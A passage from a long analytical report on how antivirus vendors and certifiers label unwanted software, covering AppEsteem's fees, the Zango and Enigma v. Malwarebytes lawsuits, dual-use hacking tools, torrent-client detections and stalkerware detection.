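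AppEsteem has a similar incentive. Its *Compliant Apps are Thriving Apps* lists certification at $1,000 or $1,300 a month for each program, with a six-month minimum, and the certificate lapses if the maker stops paying for monitoring. In 2018 certification was free, and the company charged for extras such as consulting. Continuous monitoring partly addresses an earlier CSA complaint that a program could turn deceptive just after its annual check.

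AppEsteem also publishes a blacklist, and critics suspect that companies may have to pay to stay off it, which would be worse than issuing lenient certificates. The Clean Software Alliance (CSA, 2024) quoted a member who warned of "pay not to be a 'deceptor'". AppEsteem doesn't charge to re-evaluate a listed program or remove it from the list, which is a good answer to the simplest form of the accusation. As a trade association, the CSA also had an interest in the dispute. Another member it quoted was a former chief technology officer of ironSource, one of the pay-per-install companies.

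Paying customers have nevertheless received gentler treatment. AppEsteem (2018) cut back its advance warnings to other companies because only its certification customers had fixed violations quickly, although it later offered free warnings to anyone who registered. In August 2026, a customer submitted a program that disabled Microsoft Defender, inserted malicious ads into every browser and didn't uninstall properly. The customer blamed an AI coding tool and withdrew the program after AppEsteem threatened to list it unless distribution stopped (AppEsteem, *Residential Proxies*, 2026). The withdrawal probably protected new users faster than a listing would have, but AppEsteem's account doesn't name the program, so existing users couldn't learn from it that they were affected.

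Antivirus companies provide a check on AppEsteem that TRUSTe's website seals lacked. If AppEsteem certified bad programs, antivirus companies could detect them anyway, and developers would have less reason to pay for certification. But this check is weakened because AppEsteem also tests and scores those companies' products. In July 2024 Batchelder was also president and chief executive of the Anti-Malware Testing Standards Organization (AMTSO), which sets standards for such tests, and AMTSO (2024) had AppEsteem's test on its calendar that month. The CSA argued that the two roles could pressure antivirus companies into following AppEsteem's lists. That is plausible, but the CSA's announcement gives no example of a company that did so under pressure.

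AppEsteem's attempt to give developers a voice also did not create much independence. Batchelder incorporated CleanApps.org, recruited its first board from AppEsteem's customers and then stepped aside. AppEsteem later included CleanApps.org membership in its premium subscription, which lends some support to the CSA's claim that AppEsteem's fees funded the group.

In *Industry approach for Unwanted Software Criteria & Clean Requirements*, Vukcevic and Sejtko (2018) proposed an organization that would only maintain a free list of criteria, under the antivirus industry's control, and would not certify or flag programs. This would remove the fees, but developers would again have to ask each vendor for a verdict.

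## Two lawsuits over the label

A developer who thinks a security vendor has misclassified its program can ask the vendor for a review and, if that fails, can sue. In 2007 Zango, an adware company, sued Kaspersky for blocking its programs. In 2016 Enigma Software Group, an EnigmaSoft affiliate that sold SpyHunter at the time, sued its competitor Malwarebytes for labeling SpyHunter a PUP and a threat. Both cases reached the US Court of Appeals for the Ninth Circuit, whose rulings bind federal courts in California and eight other western states. The court gave Kaspersky almost complete protection and Malwarebytes much less.

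### Zango's bargain

Zango was the later name of 180solutions, the adware company whose admission to COAST had helped break up the group. It offered a free catalog of videos, games, music and software tools. According to the Ninth Circuit's *Zango, Inc. v. Kaspersky Lab, Inc.* (2009), customers got access by installing one of four Zango programs and agreeing to see ads while they browsed. Two of the programs also had paid versions without ads.

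The FTC had investigated how Zango obtained that agreement. In November 2006 Zango settled for $3 million without admitting wrongdoing. The settlement, which can't expire before 2027, required express consent before installation and an effective way to uninstall. It also barred Zango from using any program it had owned before 2006, except Hotbar, to communicate with people's computers or show ads on them. In effect, Zango had to give up much of the audience it had gathered under its old practices.

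Kaspersky's product still classed Zango's programs as adware, which Kaspersky counted as malware. Zango replied that it now installed its software only with consent and made removal easy. It complained mainly that Kaspersky's customers couldn't override the classification. By Zango's account, the product disabled its toolbar and showed a warning each time a Zango program tried to go online. Users could skip the warning, but the checkbox for turning it off didn't work, so they eventually gave up and let Kaspersky block the program. People who clicked "Allow" when they tried to download Zango's software got a second message that denied access to the file. Zango didn't have the same objection to McAfee, Symantec or Webroot, because their products showed users a notice about its programs and let them ignore it.

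### Why Kaspersky was immune

Kaspersky relied on Section 230(c)(2) of the Communications Decency Act of 1996, which protects filtering. Section 230 is best known for another part, which protects websites from liability for what their users post. In 1995 a New York court had held the online service Prodigy responsible for its users' posts because it screened some of them. Congress worried that such rulings would discourage companies from offering tools to block pornography, so it gave the makers of those tools immunity from civil suits.

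The Ninth Circuit applied the relevant paragraph, 230(c)(2)(B), in four steps:

1. The defendant must provide an "interactive computer service", which includes filtering software that gives many users access to a server. Kaspersky's customers connected to its servers for updates.
2. The software must filter or screen content, as antivirus software does.
3. The defendant's action must give others "the technical means to restrict access" to material. Kaspersky did this by supplying its product.
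4. The provider or the user must consider the material obscene, violent, harassing or "otherwise objectionable". Zango had disputed this point in the district court, but on appeal it left the argument to its reply brief, which was too late.

Zango objected that almost every program now updates itself online, so this reading would make the whole software industry immune. The court answered that the second and third steps exclude word processors and video games. Zango also argued that the paragraph covers tools that help users filter, and that Kaspersky was overriding its users' choices. The court replied that users had chosen to install Kaspersky's product and could switch to a less restrictive one.

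That second answer is weaker because someone who buys an antivirus product agrees to filtering in general, much as someone who clicks "Express Install" agrees to a bundle, but the buyer may not have agreed to any particular block.

The court noted that Kaspersky and Zango disagreed about how dangerous Zango's programs were, but it never decided who was right. It didn't need to, because the immunity would have protected Kaspersky even if its label was mistaken.

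Judge Raymond Fisher agreed with the result only because of what Zango had failed to argue. He warned that a vendor could use the immunity to block programs "for anticompetitive purposes or merely at its malicious whim". His example was a browser whose maker secretly filtered search results to hide sites that criticized it or favored its competitors. Users who didn't know about the filter would have no reason to switch browsers or complain, so the market couldn't correct the abuse. Kaspersky's lawyers said the company's product warned users before blocking anything, but conceded that the immunity didn't depend on a warning.

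The Anti-Spyware Coalition, McAfee and Sunbelt were among those who filed a brief supporting Kaspersky, but even they proposed limiting the immunity to blocking done in good faith. The paragraph of Section 230(c)(2) that protected Kaspersky has no good-faith requirement, although another paragraph does. Fisher thought the courts or Congress would have to deal with the problem later.

### Malwarebytes changes its criteria

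The problem came up in a dispute between two security companies. From 2008 to 2016, Malwarebytes did not flag Enigma's products. On 5 October 2016 it announced tougher criteria for PUPs, which Judge Patrick Bumatay quoted in his dissent to the Ninth Circuit's *Enigma Software Group USA, LLC v. Malwarebytes, Inc* (2023). Malwarebytes listed eight grounds for the label:

- obtrusive or deceptive advertising, branding or search practices
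- excessive or deceptive distribution, including opt-out bundling
- aggressive or deceptive behavior, especially around purchases and licenses
- unnecessary or deceptive changes to system or browser settings
- difficulty in removing the program
- mostly negative feedback or ratings from users
- a worse experience for the user
- other practices that people generally accept as adware, scareware, grayware or otherwise unwanted

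The first five criteria resemble other vendors' rules. The last three depend largely on what people think of a program, as Microsoft's "poor industry reputation" category does. Malwarebytes added that it would sometimes list a program that didn't fit the criteria neatly, saying "we use our judgment." It admitted that it made mistakes, gave an email address for appeals, and reserved the right to change the criteria without notice.

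Under the new criteria, Malwarebytes flagged SpyHunter and the privacy and cleanup tool RegHunter as PUPs and threats. It classed them as scareware, which it defined as programs that find harmless files and browser cookies and present them in an alarming way. SpyHunter's free version scanned for problems, but users had to buy the full version to remove them. Malwarebytes's concern was not unusual, since Microsoft and AppEsteem later wrote rules about that sales method.

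Enigma thought the real reason was revenge for its existing lawsuit against Bleeping Computer, a website that reviewed security software, in which it had subpoenaed Malwarebytes for evidence. Enigma alleged that the site published falsehoods about its products and earned commissions from Malwarebytes for recommending Malwarebytes instead. If that is true, Malwarebytes was paying a website that helped create the negative opinion considered under Malwarebytes's new criteria.

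Enigma sued on 7 October, two days after the change, according to the case history in a June 2024 order in *Enigma Software Group USA LLC v. Malwarebytes Inc* (Northern District of California). The Ninth Circuit's 2019 opinion instead dates the suit to early 2017. In December Enigma released a "Countermeasure", an installer that disabled Malwarebytes's products so that customers could run SpyHunter. Malwarebytes responded by blocking Enigma's websites with the message "Malicious Website Blocked", but later lifted the block.

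As in Zango's case, the companies disagreed about whether users had a real choice. Malwarebytes's published policy let users exclude a program from detection. Enigma alleged that when a user restored SpyHunter from quarantine, Malwarebytes quarantined it again at the next launch.

The timing fits Enigma's theory, but it would also fit an honest decision to get stricter with everyone. AdwCleaner began flagging Enigma's products only after Malwarebytes bought the tool in October 2016, which could also be either spite or a new owner applying its own rules. Better evidence would be how many other companies' programs Malwarebytes flagged under the new criteria, and whether it treated similar scanners from non-competitors the same way.

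None of the five main rulings weighed such evidence. Malwarebytes asked the courts to dismiss the case before trial, and at that stage a judge assumes the plaintiff's factual allegations are true.

| Date | Court | Main question | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2017 | District court | Is Malwarebytes immune under Section 230? | Yes, case dismissed |
| September 2019, amended in December | Ninth Circuit | Does the immunity cover blocking for anticompetitive reasons? | No, case revived |
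| August 2021 | District court | Are the labels statements of fact? | No, case dismissed |
| June 2023 | Ninth Circuit | Are the labels statements of fact? | "Malicious" and "threat" are, "potentially unwanted program" isn't; most of the case revived |
| June 2024 | District court | Can labels inside a product count as advertising? | Yes, on the facts alleged; case continues |

### An exception for competitors

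The district court dismissed the case because it read the Zango decision as letting a vendor block whatever it found objectionable, for any reason. In *Enigma Software Group USA, LLC v. Malwarebytes, Inc.* (2019), two of three Ninth Circuit judges disagreed, holding that "otherwise objectionable" does not include software that a vendor objects to because the software benefits a competitor.

The majority relied on the goals Congress wrote into the statute, which include a competitive market, more control for users and wider use of filters. People who choose a security product trust it to block what they don't want. They wouldn't expect it to block a useful program to protect the vendor's sales. If vendors could do that freely, people would have less reason to use filters.

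Judge Johnnie Rawlinson dissented. She wrote that the statute covers material the provider "considers" objectionable and makes no exception for competitors, so the majority's real complaint was that Congress had written it too broadly. Her argument about the text was better than the majority's, but the majority was more persuasive about what users expect, and its ruling dealt with the abuse that Fisher had predicted.

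The exception leaves most of the immunity in place. Enigma also asked the court to limit "objectionable" to sexual or violent material, but the judges refused and suggested that the word could cover spam, malware and adware. An adware company that, like Zango, doesn't compete with the vendor would probably still lose a similar lawsuit.

But a company that does compete with the vendor can get past the immunity by plausibly alleging a bad motive. Malwarebytes said it had legitimate reasons for the label, and the court left that question for later because Enigma had alleged otherwise. Even a vendor with an honest verdict is open to this allegation, since it nearly always gains something when a competitor's product gets a bad label. The exception also exposes large companies more than small ones. Microsoft sells or gives away so many kinds of software that many of the developers whose programs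 it labels could call themselves competitors.

The Supreme Court declined to hear Malwarebytes's appeal, and the case returned to the district court.

### Fact or opinion

Enigma's main remaining claim was false advertising under the Lanham Act, a federal law that lets a company sue over false statements of fact in advertising, but not over opinions. In August 2021 the district court ruled that all the labels were opinions and dismissed the case. Malwarebytes called the dismissal a "final ruling" in its announcement and quoted the judge's reasoning that users knew the criteria behind a PUP verdict and could reverse the quarantine. In *As Expected, Malwarebytes Defeats Enigma’s Lawsuit Without Section 230’s Help*, Goldman assumed that the case would go back to the Ninth Circuit, and it did.

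The Ninth Circuit had distinguished fact from opinion in an earlier case, *Ariix v. NutriSearch* (2021), about a guide to nutritional supplements. The guide rated products up to five stars based on 18 criteria. The court treated the stars as opinion because choosing which criteria to count takes judgment, even if each one is scientific. The guide also awarded a medal to manufacturers that followed federal manufacturing standards and had an approved laboratory certify their labels. Whether a manufacturer met those two conditions was a matter of fact, so withholding the medal from one that did could be a false statement of fact.

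In June 2023, two of three judges decided that "malicious" and "threat" were factual claims. They reasoned that when a security company uses those words, an ordinary user will think it has found malware. They defined malware as software created to gain unauthorized access to a computer for a "nefarious purpose", and thought a court could objectively determine whether a program fits that definition. Enigma would still have to prove that the labels were false.

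The same judges, however, agreed with the dissent that "potentially unwanted program" was not specific enough to support a Lanham Act claim, so all three judges agreed on that label. In a footnote, the majority called the term "too vague to be considered a factual assertion".

Not all press and academic accounts of the ruling mention the exception for the label "potentially unwanted program" (PUP). Tushnet (2023), in *The fact/opinion divide*, correctly reported that the court reversed "except as to 'PUP.'" Bloomberg Law's *Enigma Suit Over Malwarebytes Blocking Programs Revived Again* (2023) instead listed "potentially unwanted" among the labels that could support a false advertising claim. A Harvard Law Review comment, *Enigma Software Group USA, LLC v. Malwarebytes, Inc*, overstated the ruling in its subtitle, which said the court had found screening decisions "Verifiably False". The court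 had found only that someone could prove them false.

Bumatay would have treated all three terms as opinions. He argued that they describe a spectrum with no fixed point at which a program becomes a threat. Enigma had cited a glossary from the US standards agency NIST to show that "threat" has an accepted meaning, but he found at least 20 definitions there. Malwarebytes's user guide warned that some items it listed as threats were not malicious.

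He also accused the majority of changing the subject. He said Malwarebytes had never called Enigma's programs malware and had used "malicious" only for Enigma's websites, and that "calling a website malware is like calling a street address a criminal." The majority answered that Malwarebytes's "Threat Scan" treated PUPs as malware by default, and that Enigma's customers had written in to ask why its programs were "being detected as malware".

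Bumatay's evidence on "threat" is strong, because a word that covers both ransomware and a harmless item on a scan list is difficult to prove false. He is less convincing on "malicious". A user who reads that a site is malicious will expect to find something harmful there, and if there is nothing, an investigator can establish that the message was wrong. Malwarebytes might have been able to show that the message was true, since Enigma was offering an installer that disabled Malwarebytes' products.

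The majority's definition of malware depends on the author's intent, which analysts can't observe. Bumatay pointed to adware, whose users have often consented through terms they didn't read. The weather program is that kind of software, and people could argue indefinitely about whether its purpose is nefarious.

### A scan result as an advertisement

The Lanham Act applies only to commercial advertising or promotion, and the Ninth Circuit left it to the district court to decide whether a label inside a product can qualify. Judge Edward Davila had dismissed the case twice, but on 6 June 2024 he allowed it to proceed.

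Davila found the question close. The words "malicious" and "threat" aren't advertisements by themselves. But Enigma alleged that most of Malwarebytes's users had the free version, that its 14-day trial of extra features was meant to sell the paid one, and that the word "threats" appeared near an "Upgrade Now" button. Based on those allegations, he concluded that a label on a competitor's product could work as an advertisement for Malwarebytes. The labels also named particular products, and Malwarebytes stood to gain from the labels.

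Malwarebytes argued that the labels couldn't have deceived anyone because it had published what it meant by them. Similar disclosures had helped it win in 2021. This time Davila considered it too early to say how well the disclosures worked, because Enigma alleged that hundreds of its customers had complained and that some had canceled orders. Users may have seen the label without reading the page that explained it. Security vendors reason the same way when they refuse to accept a line in a software maker's EULA as adequate notice.

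*Is a free trial version "commercial speech"?* (Tushnet, 2024) described the order as the latest in a long-running dispute. The order gave Malwarebytes 14 days to answer three remaining claims. Nearly eight years after Enigma sued, no court had decided whether the label fit SpyHunter.

### Whether the rulings deter honest labels

Eric Goldman, a law professor at Santa Clara University who helped file briefs supporting Malwarebytes, has criticized the rulings at each stage. In *The 9th Circuit Keeps Trying to Ruin Cybersecurity*, he argued that the length and cost of the case matter more than who finally wins, because a vendor that wants to make money will avoid any label that could start a lawsuit lasting many years. A vendor that is unsure about a program will let it through, particularly if the program's maker can claim to be a competitor.

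This argument is strongest for security software. Fake or useless scanners have been among the most common unwanted programs, and their makers can say they compete with every antivirus company. The exception therefore helps some of the companies that most deserve a bad label. Vendors have largely lost the immunity that let them end lawsuits from these companies early and cheaply.

After the 2024 order, Goldman predicted in *This Case Keeps Wrecking Internet Law* that most security vendors would never again call another vendor's product malicious, a threat or a PUP, even if it deserved the label. He also objected to treating a scan result as advertising. The paid version shows the same labels as the trial, so the same words would be advertising before the sale but not after it. He compared this with a publisher that promotes a book by giving away an excerpt that happens to attack a competing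 publisher.

Goldman's prediction about vendors goes beyond his evidence, since he doesn't name a vendor that has changed a verdict out of fear. It also goes beyond the rulings on one point, because the Ninth Circuit had held that the PUP label can't support a false advertising claim. Malwarebytes flagged a new version of SpyHunter in August 2018, while Enigma's first appeal was pending. But Malwarebytes had a ruling in its favor at the time, so its decision doesn't show what a vendor would do now.

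Competitors also have real reason for concern, because a security product can remove another company's program from a customer's computer, and few customers can judge whether the stated reason is true. According to Enigma's complaint, EnigmaSoft asked Malwarebytes in 2018 to explain and reconsider the new verdict, but Malwarebytes gave no formal explanation and did not change it. Under complete immunity, Enigma would have had no legal remedy, even if Malwarebytes had acted purely to hurt a competitor.

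Both sides have a point. The main problem is that a court can't tell at the start of a case whether a vendor applied a label honestly or maliciously, so it must either dismiss some good claims or let some bad ones run for years. A vendor can improve its chances of getting out of a case early by keeping a record of the behavior it found and of the non-competitors' programs it flagged for the same reason. The record won't stop a determined plaintiff from suing, but it would make a claim of bad motive harder to sustain once a court looks at evidence.

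### What this means for anyone who publishes a label

Much depends on the wording. Suppose a security company publishes one of these statements about the weather program. Under the 2023 opinion and the supplements case, a court would probably treat them as follows:

| Statement | Probable treatment |
|---|---|
| "This program is potentially unwanted" | Opinion |
| "Two stars out of five" | Opinion, even if the rating uses objective criteria |
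| "Our weather program is better" | Opinion |
| "This program is malicious" | Fact |
| "Uninstalling this program does not restore your home page" | Fact |

The company can be sued over the last statement if it's wrong, but can defend it by running the uninstaller in front of a witness. "Malicious" is riskier because the company would have to prove something about the program's purpose. Under these rulings, a company is therefore safer with either a vague label or a specific, provable description of behavior than with a strong general word. The vague label is cheaper to defend than the specific description, but gives the user much less information.

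Vague criteria also have a legal advantage. Bumatay cited Malwarebytes's references to its own judgment, and its right to change the criteria without notice, as proof that the PUP label was an opinion. AppEsteem's rules are fairer to developers because they specify what a tester checks. Because of that specificity, an AppEsteem verdict looks more like the supplement guide's medal than its stars, and a developer could more easily prove it false.

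The mild label still carries some legal risk, because a product usually does more than display it. The Ninth Circuit also revived Enigma's claim that Malwarebytes had wrongfully interfered with its business. That claim covers the PUP label, the blocked installations and the automatic quarantine, and under New York law it depends on malice or dishonest means. A vendor that labels a program and leaves it running takes less legal risk than one that removes it. The words around the label also matter, and Malwarebytes might have been in a stronger position if its product had not listed PUPs as "threats" beside a button for buying the full version.

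This gives vendors a reason to choose the mildest label, even for a program that deserves a worse one. But even a mild label may be disputed. The makers of AppSuite PDF Editor, a program with a hidden backdoor, appealed against its PUP label.

A publisher with nothing to sell faces the least legal risk. Davila distinguished Enigma's case from *New.Net v. Lavasoft* (2004), in which a court had compared Lavasoft's free scanner to a magazine that reviews consumer goods and found that its verdicts were not commercial speech. By the same reasoning, a university group that published warnings about altered AI models would face little risk under the Lanham Act. An AI company that called a competitor's model "malicious" while offering its own would be much closer to Malwarebytes's position.

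## Tools the user wants and others do not

Enigma and Malwarebytes disagreed about whether people with SpyHunter on their computers wanted it. Security products may also flag programs that their users clearly do want. For example, a network administrator installs a remote-access program to repair a colleague's computer from another building. Someone locked out of an old archive runs a password recovery tool. A student runs a key generator, which produces working license keys for software the student hasn't paid for. All three know what they are installing, and the programs do what they promise.

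The first two are dual-use tools, which people install knowingly and can use for lawful or harmful ends. A lawful use for a key generator is harder to think of, but vendors often group it with the others. Objections to all of them come from someone other than the installer, such as an employer, a software publisher or the owner of a cracked account. The usual five questions don't cover any of those people.

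### Classes for software that people could misuse

An analyst can't tell from the file alone whether the user wants a program. Kaspersky's *Adware, Pornware and Riskware* gives the example of a remote administration program. Support staff install it to fix problems from a distance, but an intruder who installs the same program gets full control of the computer. Kaspersky says an antivirus product often can't tell whether such a program is a threat without asking the user.

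Several vendors have therefore made separate classes for these tools. ESET's *Machine learning protection*, a help page, describes "potentially unsafe applications", which ESET keeps apart from PUAs. Kaspersky uses the term "riskware", while F-Secure and Microsoft have types for hacking tools:

| Vendor and class | What it covers | What happens by default |
|---|---|---|
| ESET, potentially unsafe application | Legitimate commercial software open to misuse, including remote-access tools, password crackers, keyloggers and key generators | ESET doesn't look for it |
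| Kaspersky, riskware | Legitimate programs that can do damage in the wrong hands, including tools for remote administration, monitoring and managing passwords | Detection is optional |
| F-Secure, Hack-Tool and Monitoring-Tool | Programs that bypass security mechanisms or record what a user does | A warning appears, then the program runs |
| Microsoft, Hacktool | Tools that can give someone unauthorized access to a device | Defender treats it as malware |

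ESET could therefore leave a password cracker unreported while F-Secure warns about it and Microsoft classifies it as malware. Kaspersky would label it "not-a-virus". According to Kaspersky's *Not-a-Virus*, that label covers both adware and riskware, and means the program isn't malicious but the user should know about it.

ESET's help page refers to software that people might misuse for malicious purposes. Elsewhere, ESET refers to software that attackers can abuse "if installed without user consent". The second wording covers a remote-access tool that an intruder plants, but it doesn't cover a password cracker, which causes harm when the person who installed it uses it on someone else's account.

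Sophos' *Block potentially unwanted applications* gives another reason for flagging hacking and remote administration tools: they are generally unsuitable for most business networks. This reason depends on where the program runs, so the same tool could be fine at home. Sophos leaves blocking off by default.

Leaving detection off by default makes sense if most people who have a password cracker installed it themselves, but it is a poor default for those who don't know that someone else installed one. ESET's *Potentially unsafe applications* advises people who find such a program and didn't install it to ask their network administrator or remove it, but with detection off, they would have to find it without ESET's help.

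Antivirus vendors have little reason to be careful about flagging key generators. The testing organization AV-Comparatives penalizes products for flagging clean files, but its *False Alarm Test March 2025* (2025) excludes key generators, cracks (programs that disable copy protection) and "other highly questionable tools" from its count of false alarms. A vendor can therefore flag every key generator, including those that don't harm the user's computer, without lowering its score.

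### Torrent clients and the owner of the computer

A torrent client downloads a file in pieces from other people's computers and uploads pieces in return. People use them to share pirated films and large free software packages. In March 2021, many Windows users found that Microsoft Defender had removed their torrent clients.

In the forum thread *PUA:Win32/TransmissionTorrent*, started by schrodingers.ape, a developer of the torrent client Transmission wrote that Microsoft had listed uTorrent and BitTorrent as PUAs since February 2017. The developer said Microsoft added Transmission, qBittorrent and Deluge on 2 March 2021, and objected that none of these three showed ads or installed other software. The developer thought Microsoft had "a very good reason" to list uTorrent and BitTorrent.

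Other vendors' verdicts support that distinction. TorrentFreak's *uTorrent continues to be flagged as severe threat and its not alone* (2021) reported that 19 companies on VirusTotal flagged uTorrent, for reasons including bundling and cryptocurrency mining, while hardly any flagged qBittorrent. TorrentFreak concluded that Microsoft might be blocking qBittorrent simply because it was a torrent client.

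Defender rated these programs a "severe" threat, although Microsoft doesn't consider potentially unwanted applications (PUAs) malware. One user complained that Defender kept removing qBittorrent after each restart even though he had explicitly allowed it. Some of those affected may not have known that they had turned on PUA blocking, which home users had to do themselves until August 2021, according to Microsoft's *Potentially unwanted apps are blocked by default*.

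Defender was going beyond Microsoft's own published rule when it removed torrent clients from home computers. TorrentFreak noted in March that Microsoft's criteria already limited the torrent category to enterprises, though people sometimes remember Microsoft as backing down and adding that limit later.

Microsoft seems to have corrected this slowly and without an announcement. In late March, fishnet37222 reported a new detection in *Windows Defender flags qBittorrent as PUA* (2021), and a forum administrator replied that a friend had downloaded the program again without trouble. By June, AIN.UA's *Windows 10 blocks uTorrent* (2021) reported that Defender was uninstalling uTorrent without asking but leaving other clients alone. This would fit the criteria if Microsoft objected to uTorrent's bundled offers and not to torrents. Some home users may still have been affected in the autumn, when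 alien901 reported seeing the label on a Windows 11 computer in *PUA:Win32/QBitTorrent!torrent* (2021). The forum administrator complained then that Microsoft had never explained its decision.

The enterprise limit, like the one for cryptocurrency miners, follows the sensible principle that a device's owner may decide what runs on it even if the user disagrees. If an employee pirates a film over a company's network, the company may receive the complaint, while a home computer usually has no owner other than its user for Defender to protect. The same principle lets an employer keep F-Secure's network monitor on a workstation whose user objects to it.

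Ownership can't settle every case. A man who buys his partner a phone and pays the monthly bill may well be its legal owner, but a security product still has reason to flag an app he installs to read her messages.

### How stalkerware lost its mild label

Stalkerware is software for secretly monitoring another person's device, usually a phone. The person who installs it can see the victim's messages, photos and location, and some apps also record calls. Companies sell it openly by subscription, with technical support. According to AV-Comparatives' *Stalkerware Test 2025* (2025), the buyer usually needs physical access to the phone to install it. The app then removes its icon, runs in the background and sends what it collects to a website where the buyer can log in.

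For years Kaspersky flagged these apps as "not-a-virus", the same label it gave to adware. It found them on 58,487 mobile devices in 2018. On 3 April 2019 it announced Privacy Alert, a new warning to users of its Android product that an app could be spying on them. In Kaspersky's *Could Someone be Spying on You Through Your Phone* (2019), its researcher Alexey Firsh credited digital rights groups such as the Electronic Frontier Foundation with prompting the company to review how it treated such software.

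Kaspersky's *The stalkerware problem, and its solution*, published that November, admitted that the label "not-a-virus" could mislead people into thinking an app was acceptable. It also gave two reasons for not calling stalkerware malicious and deleting it. The first was that selling stalkerware was lawful in some countries and a security company may not mark lawful software as malicious. That overstates the restriction, at least in the United States, where Kaspersky had won almost complete legal protection for blocking Zango's programs ten years earlier.

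The second reason is much better. Automatically removing the app, which is the normal response to malware, could put the victim in danger. The person who installed it will notice when it stops sending data, and organizations that help victims of domestic abuse had seen this lead to violence.

Five security companies (Avira, G DATA, Kaspersky, Malwarebytes and NortonLifeLock) and five nonprofits founded the Coalition Against Stalkerware in November 2019. The nonprofits included EFF and groups that work with victims or perpetrators of domestic violence. In its launch statement, the coalition said the industry had lacked an agreed definition of stalkerware and criteria for detecting it.

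The same statement cited Kaspersky's count of affected users, which rose 35%, from 27,798 in 2018 to 37,532 in 2019. The 2018 figure is less than half the number of devices Kaspersky had reported for that year, so the two counts must cover different periods or different apps. The increase does not prove that stalking became more common. Securelist (2019), Kaspersky's research site, acknowledged that better detection might explain part of the rise.

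### Why the installer's consent isn't enough

Coalition Against Stalkerware's *Information for tech companies* gives the current definition. Software is stalkerware if it meets all of these conditions:

- Its maker offers it directly to individuals.
- It lets a remote user monitor activity on another user's device.
- That other user has not consented.
- That user gets no explicit, persistent notification of the monitoring.
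- The monitoring may facilitate abuse, harassment, stalking or violence, including surveillance of an intimate partner.

The coalition adds that requiring physical access, an unlocked screen or the right password to install an app doesn't establish the device user's consent. This matters because partners often know each other's passcodes. Suppose a man unlocks his wife's phone, reads a clear description of a monitoring app, accepts its license and grants every permission it requests. The app wasn't bundled with other software, he can control it from its website, and he can remove it with a password he has set. The app meets every criterion for consent, disclosure, control and removal for him, but none for his wife, who takes no part in the installation.

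Stalkerware makers try to fill this gap with contract terms, which typically require the customer to get permission from the person they monitor. AV-Comparatives calls such warnings "largely meaningless", because the same companies design the apps to stay hidden. The requirement for a persistent notification is more useful, since the installer can't satisfy it on the victim's behalf. The notification also gives the phone's user repeated chances to object, which fits the coalition's detection criteria, where consent must be "continuous".

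The definition focuses on technical features because, as Coalition Against Stalkerware's *Defining the Problem of Stalkerware* explains, most stalkerware is sold as something legitimate, such as parental control or anti-theft software. The detection criteria therefore include hiding the app after installation, giving it a random or blank name, and making it difficult to uninstall. Advertising covert spying still counts against an app, but describing an app as a tool for parents doesn't exempt it.

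The coalition has also removed a reference to purpose from its definition of stalkerware. In the original wording, quoted by FutureFive, stalkerware acted without consent or notice "in order to intentionally or unintentionally facilitate" abuse, which is contradictory because "in order to" implies intent. The current text refers only to monitoring "in a manner that may facilitate" abuse, so an analyst doesn't need to know what the maker or the buyer intended.

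Someone can still abuse a partner with software outside the definition. For example, a man may threaten his wife until she agrees to share her location through an ordinary map app. He then has her apparent consent, and the app may notify her every day, but a security product can't detect the threat. The coalition acknowledges that legitimate apps often play a part in abuse.

The coalition's advice on alerts also differs from the usual treatment of PUPs. McAfee let customers mark a PUP as trusted, but the coalition tells vendors not to let anyone put stalkerware on a safe list when the product detects it during installation, because the person holding the phone is probably the one installing it. It recommends notifying the user through a separate channel, such as email. If the product finds the app later, it should distinguish the app from ordinary malware and let the user choose whether to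 remove it. Users get this choice for their safety, rather than mainly as a matter of taste as with PUPs.

### Detection in 2025

AV-Comparatives and EFF tested 13 Android security products against 17 stalkerware apps in September 2025. The testers bought the most expensive license for each app and installed it as its maker instructed, granting all permissions and hiding the icon where the maker suggested it. They then installed each security product and ran its scans:

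| Apps detected | Products |
|---|---|
| 17 (100%) | Malwarebytes |
| 16 (94%) | Bitdefender, ESET, Kaspersky, McAfee |
| 15 (88%) | Avast, Avira, F-Secure |
| 14 (82%) | Norton, Sophos |
| 11 (65%) | G Data |
| 10 (59%) | Trend Micro |
| 9 (53%) | Google Play Protect |

One app changes a score by about six percentage points, so the differences near the top mean little. The gap between the top and the bottom matters more, especially because Play Protect is the default on so many Android phones. EFF found Play Protect's result unsurprising for the same reason. Stalkerware makers can expect to find it on the victim's phone, and some include instructions for turning it off.

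Results had improved since a similar test in 2021, when G Data also detected everything, but the next best product detected only 80–85%. G Data's rate has since fallen to 65%, so a good score doesn't last unless the vendor keeps up with new versions. Where a product offered optional detection of PUAs and riskware, the testers repeated their scans with it turned on. This found no additional apps, so these products were not missing stalkerware because of a default setting.

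Six years after the coalition's founding, most of these vendors could detect stalkerware, but their alerts didn't warn victims safely. A few products said the app was spyware or could spy on the user. Most displayed only a general message, such as "Threat detected" or "Potential unwanted app detected", which doesn't tell a victim that someone they know may be reading their messages. None of the products removed an app automatically, but most advised immediate removal, and only Kaspersky warned that this could have consequences. None sent the alert by email or another separate channel, so an abuser watching the screen remotely could have seen it too.

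### When the victim is somewhere else

With stalkerware, vendors could repair the consent test by asking a different person, because the victim carries the device on which the security product runs. For other tools, a warning on the device may never reach the person at risk:

| Program | Who installs it | Who may suffer | Whether a warning on the device can reach that person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adware | The user | The user | Yes |
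| Torrent client on a work laptop | An employee | The employer | Yes, through the administrator |
| Stalkerware | Often a partner | The phone's user | Yes, but the partner may see it too |
| Password cracker | The user | The owner of an account elsewhere | No |
| Key generator | The user | The software's publisher | No |

In the last two rows, a security product can warn only the person who is causing the harm, and that person can ignore the alert or turn off detection. The same is true when an owner chooses an AI model because its safety behavior has been openly removed. A consent test checks only whether the person running a program agreed to what it does, so these tools and the altered model can all pass.

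Vendors could instead judge a tool by what it can do to other people. Microsoft comes close to this when it defines a hacktool by the access it could provide. But antivirus products would then flag the tool even for people with good reasons to use it. For example, a tester hired by a company to find weak employee passwords by cracking them would have to override the antivirus product to do the job.

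The Coalition Against Stalkerware could partly avoid this problem because stalkerware has features that an honest user rarely needs. A parent who monitors a child's phone openly has no use for a hidden icon or a blank app name, so a vendor can flag those features without flagging ordinary parental controls. A password cracker has no such features. It works the same way whether the user has forgotten the password to their own archive or stolen someone else's, and a scanner usually can't determine whose archive it is.

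## AppSuite PDF Editor and the label as cover

A password cracker keeps doing the same thing after a vendor classifies it, but the behavior of AppSuite PDF Editor changed. Its makers advertised this free Windows program from June 2025, and for weeks it edited PDFs as promised. Then its operators sent a command that made it steal the passwords stored in people's browsers. Many security vendors classified it as potentially unwanted even though it contained a backdoor, and even after analysts had begun to describe the hidden code in public.

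### Eight weeks as a PDF editor

Truesec's *Tamperedchef* dates most of the campaign, and Steppe (2025), in *TamperedChef*, adds what the operators did once analysts had exposed them:

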